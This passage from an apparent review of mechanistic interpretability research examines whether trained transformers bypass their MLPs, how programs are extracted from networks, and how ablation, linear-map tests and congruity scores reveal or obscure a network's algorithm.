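| Plain values | One value | Weighted sum in the read-out, MLP unused |
| Plain values | Choice among tokens | Linear rule for few candidates, MLP for many |
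| Tokens | One value | Embeddings on a line, MLP unused |
| Tokens | Choice among tokens | Periodic features and MLP, at least for many candidates |

If the bypass depends on the Discrete Transformer's design, the ordinary transformer should often use its MLP even when it reads and outputs plain values. Testing this would require many random seeds, the same optimizer and weight decay in every run, and ablation of the MLP in each trained network. None of the studies above runs this test. Fu and colleagues come closest, but they vary the number of tokens in the answer and never give the network plain values.

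## What a network's structure reveals about its algorithm

Zhang and colleagues designed the Discrete Transformer so that attention moves numbers between positions and MLPs calculate with them. If trained networks always kept to such a division of labour, a researcher could work out a network's algorithm from its blocks and their connections. The argument has four steps:

1. Each kind of block suits one kind of work. Attention fetches values, the MLP does nonlinear calculation, and the read-out forms weighted sums.
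2. Training uses each block for the work that suits it.
3. Training finds the simplest solution that the blocks allow.
4. The blocks and their connections therefore show the algorithm.

There are counterexamples to every step.

### Where the argument fails

Blocks can perform more than one kind of operation. A Discrete Transformer without MLPs used an attention head to find the larger of two numbers, so attention can compare values as well as fetch them. Attention can also average. For a task whose output is the mean of all the numbers so far, Zhang and colleagues kept attention soft and treated averaging as a separate operation. MLPs can add, and the read-out can do more than add quantities when the inputs are tokens. In a counting task in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, a small GPT-2-style network receives 12 and 16 and has to continue with 12,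 13, 14, 15, 16. Its read-out contains a table that maps each number to the next, and attention controls where the counting starts and stops.

After training, a block does not always do the computation that suits it. In the gravity and free-body networks, the active MLPs only scaled and shifted numbers, which the read-out could have done. In the parity network, the MLP did most of the addition as well as the multiplication.

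Training also misses simple solutions. Without an added penalty on the read-out weights, none of the deeper Discrete Transformers produced the shortest program for the sum. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network to compute the parity of the last three bits and varied how many numbers each MLP can read. With three inputs per MLP, the root mean squared error was about 0.000003, but with two it was 0.469, close to the 0.5 that a network would get by always answering 1/2. Training failed even though two inputs are enough to solve the task. An MLP in the first layer can compute the parity of two bits, and an MLP in the second layer can combine the result with the third bit.

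Even if training did all of this reliably, knowing a network's blocks would only narrow down its algorithm. A network with one fixed-offset head and a read-out can compute a + b, a − b or any other weighted sum of the two numbers, depending on its weights. The blocks of a larger network are compatible with more algorithms. Networks trained to sort, with identical blocks, used either one attention layer or both. For copying a string with no repeated pair of neighbouring symbols, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reports two programs. One records which triples of symbols occur, using an operation that stands for an MLP, and the other uses only attention.

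A network's structure is a better guide to what it cannot do than to what it does. A transformer without an attention head cannot add the last two numbers, because nothing brings the previous number to the current position. If a network has no MLP and its heads all have fixed offsets, it can only compute weighted sums. Researchers need to test the blocks a network has to find out what it does with them.

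### Three states of a block

After training, an MLP can be unused, used linearly or used nonlinearly. Researchers can tell these states apart with two tests. In one, they replace the MLP's output with its average over the data, which removes any information about the input. In the other, they replace the whole MLP with a linear map, which multiplies the MLP's inputs by fitted weights and adds a constant.

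| State of the block | Network's outputs after averaging | Network's outputs with a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | Same | Same |
| Used linearly | Different | Same |
| Used nonlinearly | Different | Different |

By this definition, an MLP that outputs 5 for every input is unused, even if the read-out gives it a large weight.

If an MLP outputs pu + q for an input u, and the read-out gives that output a weight of w, the MLP contributes wpu + wq to the answer. The read-out could produce both terms itself, so an MLP that is used linearly can always be removed if the other weights are adjusted.

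Whether an MLP is linear also depends on its inputs. For example, an MLP that computes ReLU(a − b) is nonlinear if a and b can each be 0 or 1, because no linear map reproduces its outputs. If a is never smaller than b in the data, the same MLP computes a − b, which is linear.

Attention heads have the same three states. A fixed-offset head is linear because it attends to the same relative position whatever the numbers are, while a head that attends to the larger of two numbers is nonlinear.

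### Telling the states apart

An analysis can start with the read-out weights, considering each one together with the spread of the values it multiplies. A weight of 0.01 on a value that varies by thousands matters more than a weight of 1 on a constant. A value with a small read-out weight may still matter if later blocks read it, as the later heads do in the free-body network. In an ordinary transformer, all blocks add to one shared vector, so no block has its own read-out weights, but multiplying a block's output by the read-out matrix gives that block's direct contribution to every score.

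The next step is ablation, where the choice of replacement values can reverse the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. The model's margin is the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other questions barely changed the margin.

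The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a constant that later layers relied on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular question. Replacing a block's output with its average avoids this mistake by keeping the constant. Ablating blocks together is also useful, because if two blocks can each do the same job, removing only one may have little effect.

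If ablation changes the outputs, the researcher fits a linear map to the block. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* does this by recording an MLP's inputs w and outputs v and finding the matrix C that minimizes the squared difference between v and Cw. The matrix replaces the MLP only if the network's predictions stay almost the same. Predictions are the right test because a close fit can still lead to wrong answers, as it did for addition along a line in GPT-J.

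These tests describe one trained network, so a claim about training needs repeated runs from different random seeds. If all n runs end in a bypass, the true share of runs that do so is at least 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. This lower bound is about 90% for 30 runs and 97% for 100.

The last step is to test the network on unfamiliar inputs. This can reveal, for example, an MLP that adds with a single ReLU unit and is linear only over the range of the training data. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to build a known algorithm into the language model GPT-2-large. They wrote a program in RASP, compiled it into a small transformer, and trained GPT-2 so that a linear map of its residual stream matched the small transformer's residual stream.

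For addition, the resulting model answered 95.0% of familiar problems correctly but only 0.9% of problems with four-digit numbers. A model trained without the program scored 99.7% and 6.6%. The program helped on a balanced-brackets task, where accuracy on strings three times longer than in training was 98.5% with the program and 88.6% without it. The original programs could not solve some of the unfamiliar tests either, so a failure does not always mean that the model departed from its program. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data.

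### The sum as a test case

For the sum of the last two numbers, the published results cover only part of this procedure. Pruning deleted the read-out weights on the MLPs because they were small. The program's error was 0.000105 both before and after pruning, so the MLPs had no effect on the error at the precision Zhang and colleagues report.

Both heads copy the previous number, which makes them linear, but the duplicate, with a weight of about 0.01, is a borderline case. Networks without any head have no access to the previous number, and their error on the sum is about 0.316, so the previous number varies by roughly that much. Replacing the duplicate's output with its average would add an error of about 0.01 × 0.316, or 0.003, which is about thirty times the network's own error. The duplicate therefore counts as used, although the network could do without it if the other head's weight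 rose by 0.01.

The evidence for the remaining steps is weaker. Three seeds are too few to establish how often training produces a bypass, and the program may not describe the network on numbers outside the range of the training data. Each head in the program always copies the previous number, but a head's attention scores in the network depend partly on the numbers themselves, through an encoding that divides the training range into bins. Outside that range, the scores could favour a different position. The test for a fixed offset also allows some exceptions.

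### How extraction can make a network look simpler

Simplifying a formula preserves the function but can remove the evidence of how the network computes it. A network can add a and b in the read-out, through an MLP, or half in each, and the simplified formula is a + b in all three cases. To identify a bypass, a researcher has to examine the unsimplified program, where each term still belongs to a particular block.

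Pruning can remove parts that have small weights individually but matter together. Suppose ten heads copy the previous number and each has a read-out weight of 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would delete all ten, although together they supply the whole number. The error would rise sharply, so comparing the error before and after pruning would reveal the problem. A threshold on weights also ignores how much the values they multiply vary.

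*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* keeps the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, so the program can omit a mechanism that affects only the remaining inputs. In the addition of long numbers, for example, a carry that travels across several columns is rare, and a program that ignored such carries could still meet the 90% threshold.

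### Programs from recurrent networks

In 2024, Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), an early system for automatically extracting programs from trained networks. It trains a small recurrent network, simplifies its weights, and groups its memory states into clusters that stand for bits or whole numbers. It then searches for formulas that describe how the states change and how they produce the outputs. MIPS found a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write programs from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved.

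| Family of tasks | Solved by MIPS | Not solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last k numbers | k = 2 to 7 | |
| Parity of the last k bits | k = 2 and 3 | k = 4 |
| Running total modulo m | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Largest or smallest number so far | | Both |

Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures come from the extraction. They describe two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the table of states, so the search for an exact formula fails. In others, the memory holds continuous quantities that do not form clusters, as happened when the task was to find the most common number so far.

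MIPS succeeded on every summation task in the benchmark, but this does not show that training prefers linear mechanisms. Its search for the smallest working network first minimises the number of layers between the memory and the output. With a single layer, the output is a weighted sum of the memory, so the search itself favours a linear read-out. MIPS also trains five networks of each size and needs only one of them to be perfect. When the clusters stand for bits, it tries every labelling (24 for two bits, 40,320 for three) and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

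### Programs from ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* starts from standard GPT-2-style networks trained in the ordinary way. It first rewrites each network as a program in which every path through the attention heads has its own variable. The program begins with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer makes four new variables from every existing one, and its MLP adds one more variable. There are 11 variables after one layer and 1,406 after four.

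Attention can compare any two of these variables, so the number of lines grows even faster. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Pruning reduced both to the same three-line program, which counts how often each character occurs and outputs the most common one.

The researchers trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Whether extraction worked depended strongly on whether the network had learned to handle the longer strings.

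| Type of task | Programs found where the network handled longer strings | Programs found where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The result supports a link between short programs and generalisation to longer inputs. It is weaker evidence about what training usually produces, because for each task the researchers kept the network that generalised best. Extraction failed for some networks that did not generalise, even when the program had to match them only on strings of the training length, so their mechanisms may not be short even at that length.

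The extracted programs contain blocks in different states. In one formal language, every string consists of one or more a's, then one or more b's, and so on up to e, so the current symbol determines which symbols can come next. The program for this language is a single table in the read-out. To the extent that the program is faithful to the network, the network bypassed both its attention and its MLPs, even though it had none of the Discrete Transformer's special features.

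The program for sorting a list uses an MLP for a nonlinear step. Attention collects the numbers larger than the current one, giving the most weight to the smallest. An operation that represents the MLP then turns this mixture into a clear choice of one number.

Simpler tasks did not always produce simpler programs. For strings of nested brackets, the shortest program came from a network trained on a maximum depth of four. This program counts opening and closing brackets with equal attention weights and then applies thresholds. The programs for depths of two and twelve use the same approach but weight the two kinds of bracket differently, which complicates the later steps. Extraction failed for depth three because the method requires replacing layer normalization with a linear operation, which did not work in that network.

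### Transformers with hand-written weights

To judge whether a trained network found the simplest mechanism, a researcher needs to know how simple a mechanism can be. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, asked language models to write the weights of small transformers instead of training them. Each language model could test its network on examples and revise the weights over 30 to 50 rounds.

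The 13 algorithmic tasks included multiplication and sorting. In all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the finished network got all 2,000 new examples right. These runs usually reached high accuracy early, then spent most of their rounds shrinking the network, from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average.

The network for the greatest common divisor repeats one step. It replaces the first number, A, with |A − B| and the second, B, with the smaller of A and B, until the second number is zero. The first is then the greatest common divisor. The network does this with three ReLU units, which is enough because

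|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

min(A, B) = B − ReLU(B − A).

The remaining unit can carry B unchanged, since ReLU(B) = B when B is not negative. A single block then contains both linear and nonlinear units.

The network repeats the step 1,000 times, and Mehta and colleagues tested it on three-digit numbers. For 999 and 1, the procedure takes exactly 1,000 steps. For 2,000 and 1, it would need about twice as many, so the network would predictably stop too early and fail, even with perfect accuracy on the test data.

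To check that the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words. A new session then rebuilt each network from its description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were fully accurate, and they averaged 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for networks the model built without a description.

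Networks written by language models give researchers known mechanisms for testing their methods, but their sizes are not a final measure of simplicity. The smallest accurate networks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These are only the smallest networks each model found, and smaller ones may exist.

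### Whether two networks share an algorithm

Comparing two networks' algorithms may be easier than describing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a score for making this comparison, called congruity. They create a variant of each network by changing parts that play no role in the task, which should leave its algorithm the same. Then they check whether a network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of values count as close if a linear map can turn one into the other.

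Each round makes this check once for each network. If the network is closer to its own variant in s checks over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks are interchangeable, each check is equally likely to go either way. The network is then closer to its own variant in about half of the 2n checks, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If both networks are always closer to their own variants, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

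Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and produced 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting solutions, but 0.01 between sorting solutions and those that look for duplicates.

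Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on finding the indirect object of a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier studies to know which parts the task does not need, and they used this knowledge to create the variants.

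Congruity may also fail to detect a bypass. A network that adds a and b in the read-out has both values in its final residual stream. A network that adds them through a linear MLP also has a + b there. A linear map can turn either set of values into the other, so the two networks would look equivalent even though only the second depends on its MLP.

### More than one explanation for one network

Extraction methods usually return a single program, but several incompatible descriptions may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could check every candidate description. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three units, trained on XOR (the parity of two bits).

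Researchers commonly use two strategies to identify a network's algorithm, and in one study both produced more than one answer. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its units as logic gates. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. To test a match, researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and the same algorithm matched different groups of units.

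Redundancy is one reason several different circuits can each reproduce a network's answers. Suppose a network computes XOR by two separate routes, adds half of each result, and answers 1 if the total is above 1/4. Either route alone gives a total of 1/2 when the correct answer is 1 and 0 otherwise, so each gives the right answer on every input. The full network uses both routes, so a description of only one would be incomplete.

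Yavuz found a similar problem in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. He used questions that need two facts, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered the simpler question about the country. In most cases, this made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. The full group changed the answer in 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of these, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the answer alone.

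A researcher who found only one of these subsets might wrongly conclude that the model stores the country only there. Values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption, and the experiment does not show that any subset stores the country exclusively.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, different inputs for the same task produce circuits with different structures but the same function. If that is typical, the choice of circuit may not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable, so the researcher's choices can change the conclusion. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues that the field needs a basic unit of explanation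 that is provably unique, and proposes one.

These doubts are less serious for the claim that a network bypasses its MLP than for a full account of its algorithm. If the output stays the same whatever value the MLP produces, no correct explanation can give the MLP a role. The claim still depends on the range of inputs and on how small a change in output must be to count as none, but researchers can state both in advance. When a network does use its MLP nonlinearly, the test shows that the MLP contributes something but not what it contributes.

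### Larger models

Researchers can apply the same tests to large language models, but the results are harder to generalise. A model that performs many tasks may use an MLP for one prompt but not another. In Yavuz's experiments, the effect of a group of neurons carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions. Researchers who label a component "unused", for example, should therefore state which task and prompts the label covers.

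Extracting whole programs is a more distant goal. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* argues that a short program is unlikely to describe an entire language model, because the model's training data vary too much. The method also covers only networks that encode positions as GPT-2 does, while most newer models use other schemes. Researchers may still be able to extract separate programs for particular tasks. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do the same in large language models.

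Sun and Toneva compared models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, and their scores suggest that Pythia-2.8b and the much smaller Pythia-160M use the same algorithm to find the indirect object. If such results hold up, researchers could study the small model and apply their findings to the large one, at least on that task. But Pythia-160M also scored unexpectedly high against one of the GPT-2 models, and the reason is unclear.

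For most language tasks, no known algorithm exists to compare a model with. Mehta and colleagues also had language models write networks for four such tasks. The networks for judging a sentence's sentiment, classifying questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another did better than always giving the most common answer, but the network for recognising paraphrases did worse. The networks had around 190,000 parameters, far more than the algorithmic networks, and relied on long lists of rules. The sentiment network alone contains 1,515 hand-written word patterns.
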